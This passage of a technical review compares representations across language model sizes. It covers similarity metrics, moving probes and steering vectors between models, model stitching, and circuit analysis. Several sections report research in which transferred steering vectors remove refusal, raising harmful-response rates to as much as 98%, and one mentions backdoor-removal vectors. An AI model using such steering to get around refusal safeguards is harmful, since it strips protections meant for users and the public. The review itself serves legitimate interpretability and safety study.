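Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs. For unrelated Gaussian activations with d coordinates each, measured on n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that gives:

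| Coordinates in each model | CKA between unrelated activations |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |

This happens because, with few inputs and many coordinates, some coordinates in one model will correlate with some in the other by chance, and CKA sums these correlations. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

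Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. They then rescale the real score so that zero is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.80 and the real score is 0.85, the corrected score is 0.25.

After this correction, most of the global trend disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

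This criticism applies less to the Gemma comparisons, because random pairs of latents serve much the same purpose as shuffled inputs. The random pairs had SVCCA scores close to zero, so width cannot explain a score of 0.7.

### Which relations converge, and how finely

Neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA uses all inputs and depends on numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two differences with a measure that uses all inputs but ignores exact distances. They connected all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible tree of links and counted the links that both trees contained. This overlap also grew with capability after correction, so the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

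You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if its relative length differed between the models. At their most tolerant setting, a 10% difference reduced the weight to 0.91, and at a stricter setting it reduced the weight almost to zero. Convergence weakened as the requirement became stricter, both locally and globally. Models increasingly group the same inputs together, but the distances between those inputs match much less closely.

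Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how detailed even this agreement is. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It remained stable when they instead set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection. They also found that the reported rise in agreement as language models get stronger levels off for recent models.

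The vision and language models share a rough sorting into categories but subdivide it differently, so two models can share a rough description without either one's details refining the other's. This result, however, compares text models with image models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same medium stayed high in larger collections, which is more relevant to comparing two language models.

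### Does the larger model predict the smaller one better?

SVCCA, RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap give the same result if the two models are swapped. Refinement, however, predicts an asymmetric relationship, in which the larger model's representation determines the smaller model's but not the reverse.

The table compares two imaginary pairs of models. In the nested pair, the small model represents one property of the input, and the large model represents that property and an independent second one with equal variance. In the overlapping pair, both models represent the first property, and each also represents a second property that the other lacks, with 64% as much variance as the first.

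| Pair | CKA | Variance of the small model that the large one predicts | Variance of the large model that the small one predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |
| Overlapping | 0.71 | 61% | 61% |

CKA cannot distinguish them, but linear prediction in both directions can.

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, report both directions for two language models of very different sizes, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B. Their measure, information imbalance, finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in one model and looks up how that neighbour ranks in the other:

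Δ(X → Y) = 2 × (average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X) / (N − 1)

N is the number of sentences. With 1,001 sentences, an average rank of 50 gives a value of 0.1. Unrelated models have an average rank of about 500, so their value is about 1. A lower value means that X predicts Y better.

The two models predicted each other about equally well through roughly the first half of the layers, apart from a small peak near the start. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama much better than Llama predicted DeepSeek-V3. The later layers therefore fit refinement, while in the middle layers the two models look more as if they have the same information.

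This comparison covers only one pair of models, which come from different companies and differ in training data as well as size. Acevedo and colleagues also found large asymmetries within DeepSeek-V3, which size cannot explain. English sentences predicted their translations better than the translations predicted them, again mainly in later layers, and late layers tended to predict earlier ones better than the reverse. If Llama reaches a given stage of processing at a different relative depth than DeepSeek-V3, some of its disadvantage could come from comparing the wrong layers.

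A larger set of comparisons showed no advantage for size. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters on images of galaxies and other astronomical objects. They fitted linear maps between models in both directions and measured how much each map increased neighbour overlap. Across 101 pairs, the average increase was 0.059 for maps from the larger model to the smaller and 0.062 for maps in the other direction.

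These models came from five families with different training methods, so two models' representations may overlap without either containing the other. Neighbour overlap was also low in the study's main experiment, which compared each model's representations of the same objects in two sky surveys. It averaged 0.022 without a linear map and 0.042 with one. With overlap this low, a modest advantage for larger models might not be visible. The result still counts against the idea that a larger model generally contains a smaller one's representation in a form that a linear map can extract.

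Comparisons between vision and language models show no sign of a size effect either. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that similarity depends on the direction of comparison for all 22 vision models tested. The difference between the two directions was about as large for a vision model with 5.7 million parameters as for one with 7 billion.

Even a clear advantage for the larger model would need a control. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in linear networks, how well one hidden layer predicts another depends mainly on whether the representations are specific to the task, and much less on whether the two networks compute the same function. A large model might therefore predict a small one well because it retains more of the input, including parts it never uses. It also has more coordinates for a linear map to use.

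An untrained model as wide as the large one would show how much of the large model's advantage comes from width alone. A second small model trained from a new seed would show how well two models of the same size predict each other. Both controls are practical for a family such as Pythia, whose models were trained on the same data in the same order. If the large model predicted the small one better than either control did, and the small model predicted the large one less well, the result would be much stronger evidence of refinement than another high similarity score.

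## Moving probes and steering vectors from a small model to a large one

Researchers can directly test whether a small model's features function in a larger one. They develop a probe or steering vector on the small model, convert it with a map between the two models' activation spaces, and check whether it still works in the larger model.

### Fitting the map

To fit the map, researchers run the same texts through both models and record the activations at one layer of each. Let h be the small model's activation vector for a token and H the large model's for the same token. An affine map consists of a matrix M and an offset b, chosen so that

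H ≈ Mh + b

Least squares finds the M and b with the lowest average squared error. The texts need no labels.

A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations, such as those for happy and sad texts. If Mx + b maps an activation x in the small model to one in the large model, the offset b cancels in the subtraction, so a steering vector v in the small model becomes Mv in the large one.

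A probe needs a map in the opposite direction. It computes a score w·h from the small model's activations, so to use it on the large model we first have to estimate h from H. If h ≈ NH + c, the score is

w·(NH + c) = (Nᵀw)·H + a constant

The probe's direction w therefore becomes Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the matrix N with its rows and columns swapped.

### From two dimensions to three

Suppose a small model represents a review as the vector (s, f), where s is the positivity of its wording and f is its formality. A larger model also represents sarcasm (r), which averages zero and varies independently of s and f. The larger model's activation for the same review is (s, f, s + r + 4).

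The small model has no information about r, so the best estimate of r is its average, which is zero. Least squares therefore maps (s, f) to (s, f, s + 4). In the other direction, s and f are the larger model's first two coordinates, so N drops the third.

| Direction | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for positive wording | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Steering vector for formality | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
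| Probe for positive wording | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The probe and the steering vector for positive wording have the same direction in the small model but different directions in the large one. If we steered with the large model's probe, (1, 0, 0), s would rise by 1, but r would fall by 1 because the third coordinate stays the same. If we used its steering vector, (1, 0, 1), as a probe, the score would be 2s + r + 4, which mixes in sarcasm.

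This mistake can make probes perform much worse in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes moved into Gemma with the correct rule reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. Those moved with the rule for steering vectors reached at most 17%.

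In the example, every steering vector from the small model has the form (x, y, x). These vectors fill a plane that does not contain the direction for sarcasm, (0, 0, 1). In general, a map from a d-dimensional space reaches at most d dimensions of the larger space. An affine map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B therefore misses at least 1,280 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

### Joining two models

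Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions for three pairs of models. They trained the two maps together to minimise the sum of four squared errors:

‖Mh + b − H‖² + ‖NH + c − h‖² + ‖h after a round trip − h‖² + ‖H after a round trip − H‖²

A round trip applies one map and then the other. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other.

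The researchers then ran the early layers of one model, mapped the result, and finished the computation in the other model. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
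| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues take these results as support for weak universality, the view that models share many but not all features. The joined models predict text, but all are worse at it than the small model alone.

Refinement predicts that mapping down is easier than mapping up, and it was in all three pairs. For Gemma, switching to the 2B model partway through raised the loss by 0.21 over that of the 2B model alone, while switching to the 9B model raised it by 0.92 over that of the 9B model alone. The gap between the two directions was smaller for Pythia (0.61 down and 0.85 up) and GPT-2 (0.28 and 0.31). As with the linear predictions in the previous section, part of the advantage may come from the larger model having more coordinates for the map to use.

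Round trips are less informative. Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1% in every pair, but a larger space almost always has room for a recoverable copy of a smaller one. Mapping the large model's activations into the small model's space and back raised the large model's loss by 1.4% to 13%. In the example with reviews, this second trip turns (s, f, s + r + 4) into (s, f, s + 4) and loses the sarcasm.

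### Starting a large SAE from a small one

The same maps can convert an SAE. We map the large model's activation into the small model's activation space, apply the small model's SAE, and map the reconstruction back. The result has the form of an SAE for the large model, with the same latents but new directions.

These converted SAEs worked poorly without further training. The share of unexplained variance rose from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. The limit on reachable dimensions explains part of this, because the converted latents can't detect or write anything outside the subspace that the maps use.

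The converted SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia 160M, an SAE that began from the converted one reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than one that began from random weights. This figure accounts for fitting the maps, which takes only about 1% of the computation of a full SAE training run, but not for training the small model's SAE, which takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large model's. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the small SAE or wants both.

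The latents' directions also changed less when training started from the converted SAE, which suggests that many were already close to useful directions. But SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents, so the starting point may have influenced which of several good dictionaries training produced.

### Probes and languages

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification datasets, with Pythia 70M as the source and Pythia 160M as the target. On average, a linear probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE latents also beat probes that used randomly chosen latents on most datasets. These few-latent probes did poorly on programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same converted latents fixed this.

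For steering, the researchers computed vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in one of 20 European languages. They tested them on 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B answered in the intended language. Without steering, it did so at most 1% of the time.

| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
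| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |

Across all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked 32% of the time on average, and the transferred ones 22%. The average for the model's own vectors would probably be higher with better vectors or steering strengths. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, they worked less than 10% of the time, but the transferred vectors worked 53% to 69% of the time, so the model can be steered towards these languages.

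Greek is the most revealing failure because both models have an effective direction for it. Each model's own Greek vector worked most of the time (85% in the 2B model and 87% in the 9B model), but the map did not turn the 2B model's vector into one that was effective in the 9B model. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that steering transferred better for languages that are more common there. A map fitted on more Greek text might have succeeded.

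Vectors for following instructions, such as rules about capital letters, transferred weakly from the 2B model to the 9B model. The researchers suspect this happened because the vectors came from chat prompts, and the text used to fit the map lacked the special formatting tokens in those prompts.

### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar and punctuation stayed the same but the content changed. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a latent structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, as a latent that detects the last comma in a list would be. They called the others, such as a latent for food, semantic.

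Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the next token's score, then measured how well this product correlated between the small model and the large one. Structural latents transferred more consistently than semantic latents, which tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. They show this difference in histograms and do not give an average for either group. The pattern was clearest for GPT-2 and somewhat similar for Pythia and Gemma.

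They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while the features for grammar stay much the same, which would be a form of refinement. But they also point out that structural latents are active more often, so preserving them reduces the map's average error most. A rare semantic latent could then fail to transfer even if the larger model has an equivalent, as happened with Greek.

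### One map for many behaviours

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an affine map connects the representations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. In this account, each model stores a lower-dimensional projection of one universal set of features. If two models use the same features with the same strengths, a linear map should convert one projection into the other. The conversion can only be approximate when the small model's projection loses something that the large model keeps, like the sarcasm in the example.

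The SAE result they offer as evidence does not support a linear relationship. They fitted a linear map from the 16,384 latent directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B to those of an SAE for the 2B model. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual for these SAEs, the 2B directions taken together have a length of √16,384 = 128, so the map left (114/128)², or 79%, of the squared length unexplained. A map with 3,584 inputs, fitted to 16,384 unrelated latents, would leave about 78% unexplained. The procedure also paired latents by their positions in the two lists, which are arbitrary.

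Their steering experiments are more direct. They used vectors from Gemma 2 2B to steer the 9B model on 13 multiple-choice tasks about traits such as narcissism and openness. At each steering strength, they compared the 9B model's preferences under the transferred vector with those under its own vector. The mean correlation ranged from 0.73, for a preference for short-term rewards, to 0.98, for the belief that humans are not watching the model.

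These correlations probably overstate how well the transfer worked. They are computed across questions, and the model prefers some answers much more strongly than others even without steering. Two vectors that did almost nothing would therefore produce highly correlated preferences. Bello and colleagues do not report this correlation for a random vector.

They also include the offset b when they map a steering vector. In the example, this would turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 5) and its opposite, (−1, 0), into (−1, 0, 3). The mapped vectors would point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The size of this effect in practice depends on how large the offset is compared with the vector.

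In a separate test, a vector that makes models stop refusing harmful requests had about the same effect whether it came from the 2B or the 9B model. This test compares behaviour directly, but it covers only one behaviour, with 15 responses at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues leave open how large the size difference can be before transfer fails, and give steering a 70-billion-parameter model with vectors from a 100-million-parameter one as an untested example.

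### Fitting the map on the behaviour itself

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used linear maps without an offset to move vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main experiment, they fitted each map on the same kind of text that defined the concept.

The transferred vectors worked about as well as native ones. Vectors for harmfulness raised the share of harmful responses to harmful requests from 0–4% to 88–98%. Huang and colleagues count 4 failures in 216 cases. By a stricter count, 10 of the 108 transfers in their table scored worse than no steering. As controls, they tried random maps and, for the two Llama models, no map. On multiple-choice questions, these controls mostly pushed scores towards 50%, the level of chance.

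But a map fitted on the concept's own examples can succeed without the models having much in common. Suppose there are fewer example texts than dimensions in the small model. A linear map can then usually send every one of the small model's activations exactly to the large model's activation for the same text. If so, it also sends the average difference between positive and negative examples to the same average difference in the large model:

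M(average positive h − average negative h) = average positive H − average negative H

The right-hand side is the large model's own steering vector, so the transfer would be perfect even if the two models arranged everything else differently. Huang and colleagues' results look much like this. For one concept, survival instinct, Llama 2's probability of choosing the relevant answer was 60.00% with its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with the two transferred ones.

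Huang and colleagues' second experiment is a better test because they fitted each map on texts about an unrelated concept. This time, 22 of the 108 transfers scored worse than no steering, and the rate of harmful responses was lower than in the first experiment, at between 32% and 94%. Those rates are still far above the rate without steering, so the maps captured something general about how the models relate. But the results are weaker support for their claim of a "fundamental universality" in how language models represent concepts.

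They also moved the harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B, which has 14 times as many parameters. The vector made at least 86% of the larger model's responses harmful, but no more than 54% of the smaller model's at any strength they tried. The vector only has to shift the large model's activations in the right direction, and the model's later layers turn that shift into harmful responses. But the map used to move the vector was also fitted on texts about the concept.

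Similar caution applies to the study by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025), which supports the proposal for analog models. They moved vectors that remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and vectors that affect refusal. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map, trained it on the data that defined the vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Success with such a flexible map shows that a vector for that behaviour can be converted, but it is weaker evidence that the two models share a geometry.

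Transfer also depends on model family. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a direction from Llama 3.2 1B overcame refusal on 84% to 89% of harmful requests in two larger Llama models, but on only 20% to 29% in two Qwen2.5 models.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest gap in model size. Vitenko built a direction that makes Qwen3 1.7B less likely to stop and double-check its reasoning, mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models, and added it at paragraph breaks while they solved mathematics problems.

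| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Change on competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 32% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 4% to 7% longer, so the shorter answers do not come from the maps or from disturbing the model. The drop in performance on competition problems also transferred. Vitenko suggests that the direction may remove checks that hard problems need, though the experiments do not rule out other side effects.

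The largest model has 138 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is within the range of 20 to 200 in the proposal for analog models, although the largest model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token. The result fills part of the gap in that proposal's evidence, but only for one behaviour in one model family. Vitenko also had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

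### What a successful transfer proves

If a transferred direction outperforms a random control, this shows that the small model's direction has a counterpart in the large model with a similar effect. That counterpart may differ from the direction researchers would find by studying the large model itself. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped sentiment vectors into Gemma from the other two models, the mapped vectors were no closer to Gemma's own vector than chance, with cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02, but they still had 72% and 70% of its effect. This is probably because most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker say that their test measures what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical.

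Success also does not show that the large model has nothing further that matters to the behaviour. In the example with reviews, a transferred probe for positive wording would do well on sincere reviews, but it would also give a high score to "Great, another delay", because the small model has no representation of sarcasm. Testing the probe only on cases that the small model handles well would not reveal the problem.

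Vitenko's results suggest that larger models do hold more information. Linear maps that took activations from the 8B and 30B models into the 1.7B model's space and back recovered 58% and 69% of their variance, respectively. The rest could be information that the small model lacks or stores in a way a linear map can't use. Vitenko also used a tool trained on the 1.7B model to describe the activations of all three models in words. On the same text, the models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work, but the descriptions barely reflected these differences, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

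The large model may also use the direction differently. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head in a later layer. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head, but it also activated another, which they describe as somewhat mysterious. Testing only for the original effect would have missed this difference and made the transfer look completely successful.

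Even within one model, reading a property and changing it can require different directions. For truthfulness, steering with Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the average difference between true and false answers. Between models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The probes' advantage is partly due to a ceiling on the performance measure, and on a scale without one, they kept 65% to 79%. A steering vector may therefore transfer poorly even when a probe for the same property transfers well.

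All of these methods also need activations from the large model. Outside researchers with only an analog's weights could develop a probe or a steering vector, but they couldn't fit the map or tune the steering strength. The laboratory would have to do both, or give the researchers enough access to do them.

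## The same task in models of different sizes

A steering vector can have the same effect on two models that process it differently. Researchers therefore compare the models' circuits to find out whether a larger model carries out a task the same way as a smaller one.

### How to find a circuit

A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the model converts scores into probabilities.

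The nodes of a circuit are usually attention heads and MLPs. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. An edge carries one node's output to another. To test an edge, researchers run the model on the original sentence but replace what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted sentence, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the logit difference falls, the edge matters for the task.

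*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. Testing edges one at a time is slow, so a common shortcut estimates all their effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the original and corrupted activations by the gradient of the logit difference, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

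Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything outside it receives corrupted values:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference for the whole model (M), for the model with only the circuit intact (C), and for the model with everything corrupted (∅). If these are 3, 1.8 and −3, the faithfulness is (1.8 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.8. The score can exceed 1, because some components outside the circuit may lower the logit difference.

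### The same steps in different heads

The main evidence that circuits carry over between sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model did not learn IOI. The others, from 160 million parameters up, used similar steps:

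1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each step by disabling its heads and comparing the effect with that of disabling every component that could have supplied the same input. The known heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and more than 70% in the last step.

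The heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held up. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more nodes, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

Some details of the algorithm varied too. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads lowered the score of the correct name in the original GPT-2 small circuit, but in Pythia they lowered the score of the wrong name.

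Tigges and colleagues searched for types of head already known from GPT-2, so a larger model could have further mechanisms that produce the part of the effect those heads don't explain. They did require each head to affect the answer as well as behave in the expected way. Checking the effect on the answer is necessary because a head can have the right attention pattern without contributing to the task, as *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues from a study of three other models. Tigges and colleagues also caution that all their models come from one family, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

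Even the three-step description doesn't determine which features a model uses. The signal from the S-inhibition heads could mean "avoid John" or "avoid the first name", and both lead to "Mary". To tell them apart, we could copy the signal into a run on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Avoid John" would still produce "Mary", but "avoid the first name" would produce "John". In Pythia, the name movers use both kinds of information.

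### Predicting the larger model's circuit

If circuits correspond between sizes, a small model's circuit should help predict a large one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. Their six tasks were IOI, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions about a text, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science test.

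They began by scoring the importance of every attention head and MLP in the small model. Llama 3 1B has 528 of these components and the 3B model has 700, so a matrix W with 528 rows and 700 columns can turn one list of scores into the other:

predicted scores for the large model = (small model's scores) × W

Training converts each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1. A component with a value near 1 keeps its original activation, and one with a value near 0 receives the corrupted activation. Training then adjusts W so that the large model's output stays close to normal while as few components as possible keep their original activations. This requires many runs of the large model but no knowledge of its true circuit.

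Shao and colleagues evaluated each prediction by keeping different fractions of the highest-scoring components, measuring faithfulness each time, and taking the area under the resulting curve. An untrained W scored about 0.25. For each task, they also tested a W trained only on the other tasks. The table gives the average of these scores over tasks, next to the scores of circuits found directly in the large model. The Qwen averages leave out addition.

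| Models | Predicted from the small model | Found in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The circuits predicted for the 3B model from the 1B model were better on average than those found directly in the 3B model. Shao and colleagues suggest that their scoring method works less well in larger models, so the small model gives a cleaner signal. That doesn't explain why circuits found directly in the 8B model scored almost twice as high as those found directly in the 3B model.

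They also conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. It did weaken relative to the direct method, but only because the direct method did better on the 8B model than on the 3B model. Predictions from the 1B model were equally good for both. Predictions for the 8B model were also worse when they came from the 3B model than from the 1B model, although the 3B model is closer to it in size.

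The results for Qwen are barely better than those of an untrained W. Shao and colleagues report the ratio of the two scores, which makes the results look better. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, their best prediction from 0.5B to 1.5B scored 0.30 against 1.07 for the direct method, a "recovery" of 28%. An untrained W would score 0.25, a recovery of 23%. If we subtract that 0.25 from both scores, the recovery falls from 28% to 6%.

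These low scores don't show that Qwen's circuits change with size. When W is trained and tested on a single task, it can in principle turn the small model's scores into any list of scores for the large model, including the one found directly, so it should do well whether or not the circuits correspond. But the Qwen averages in this easier setting were only 0.29 to 0.31, which suggests that the training of W failed. The same thing happened with IOI in the GPT-2 family, where a circuit found directly in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42 but the prediction from GPT-2 small scored 0.22, even with a W trained on IOI.

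In a control test, shuffling the small model's scores before applying W reduced the result to 0.28 or less on four of the six tasks from 1B to 3B, so the predictions usually depended on which components mattered in the small model. On the easy science questions, the shuffled version still scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 without shuffling, so W may encode which components of the large model are useful for most tasks.

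According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), that would work quite well. Li and Subramani studied circuits of attention heads and MLPs in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With a gradient-based method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A better control for Shao and colleagues' method would therefore be to train one fixed list of components on the other tasks, without using the small model.

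### Factual recall in Qwen 2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports a case in which the location of a circuit seems to change suddenly with size. The task was to complete 493 statements such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh disabled attention heads in the first layer of three Qwen 2.5 models:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
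| 0.5B | 54.2% | 34.5% | 36.4% |
| 1.5B | 60.6% | 1.7% | 97.2% |
| 7B | 66.9% | 4.8% | 92.8% |

In the smallest model, the most important head was in layer 4, counting from zero. Accuracy was still 12.7% with both that layer and the first layer disabled. Venkatesh describes the change as a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, in which recall collapses to a single bottleneck.

With only three models, we can't tell how abrupt the change is or whether a second 0.5B model would behave like the first. The paper is also inconsistent about what changed. According to the text, breaking recall in the 0.5B model took eight ablations (removals of a head), but according to the results table it took one, as in the larger models. If the table is right, the smallest model already had a bottleneck, and only its location changed. The paper also describes the first-layer measurements both as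 disabling every head there and as disabling a single shared one.

The bottleneck may not be specific to facts. In the 1.5B model, disabling the same first-layer head did the most damage to both factual recall and indirect object identification (IOI). In the 7B model, the heads that mattered most for the two tasks belonged to the same group, whose members share part of their computation. Because the tasks are so different, this suggests that later layers depend on these heads for almost everything.

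*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how to check this in a small transformer with 16 heads in its first layer. Disabling all 16 reduced accuracy on the task from 84% to 13%, but also raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Disabling four particular heads reduced accuracy almost as much, to 15%, and raised the loss only to 1.82. This makes the four heads good candidates for a circuit, since disabling them does much less general damage than disabling the whole layer. Venkatesh found that disabling heads in other layers did little harm, but did not measure the loss on ordinary text.

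The measured effect of disabling a head also depends on how it is disabled. Venkatesh set part of each head's computation to zero, which can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect from zeroing a head as evidence that the model needs it in some way, not as a measure of the head's role. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, one correct and one naive. The correlation between the effects of the two methods was only 0.057.

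### Is the attention design responsible?

Venkatesh attributes the bottleneck to grouped-query attention. In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which hold the information it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Qwen 2.5 uses this design and Pythia uses the standard one. Venkatesh found that Qwen's circuits broke after 1 to 6 ablations, while Pythia's took 2 to 135.

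These counts use different units. Each layer of the 1.5B Qwen model has 12 heads and two KV heads, so disabling one KV head disables six heads. In the other two Qwen models, it disables seven. Breaking IOI required disabling one KV head in Qwen and two to five single heads in Pythia. Pythia's IOI circuits were therefore more concentrated by number of heads.

Factual recall also became more concentrated with size in Pythia, which does not use grouped-query attention. On the facts that all three Pythia models knew, breaking recall took 135 of the 144 heads (94%) in the 160-million-parameter model, 50 of 384 (13%) in the 1.4B model and 93 of 1,024 (9%) in the 6.9B model.

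Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, as Qwen 2.5 does, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the model recalls facts mainly in its MLPs, as does GPT-2 XL, which uses standard attention. Qwen 2.5 1.5B relies mainly on early attention layers. Grouped-query attention is therefore not enough to produce Qwen's pattern. It also can't explain the difference between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models, since both use it.

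Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded prompts. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

### How much circuits differ within one model

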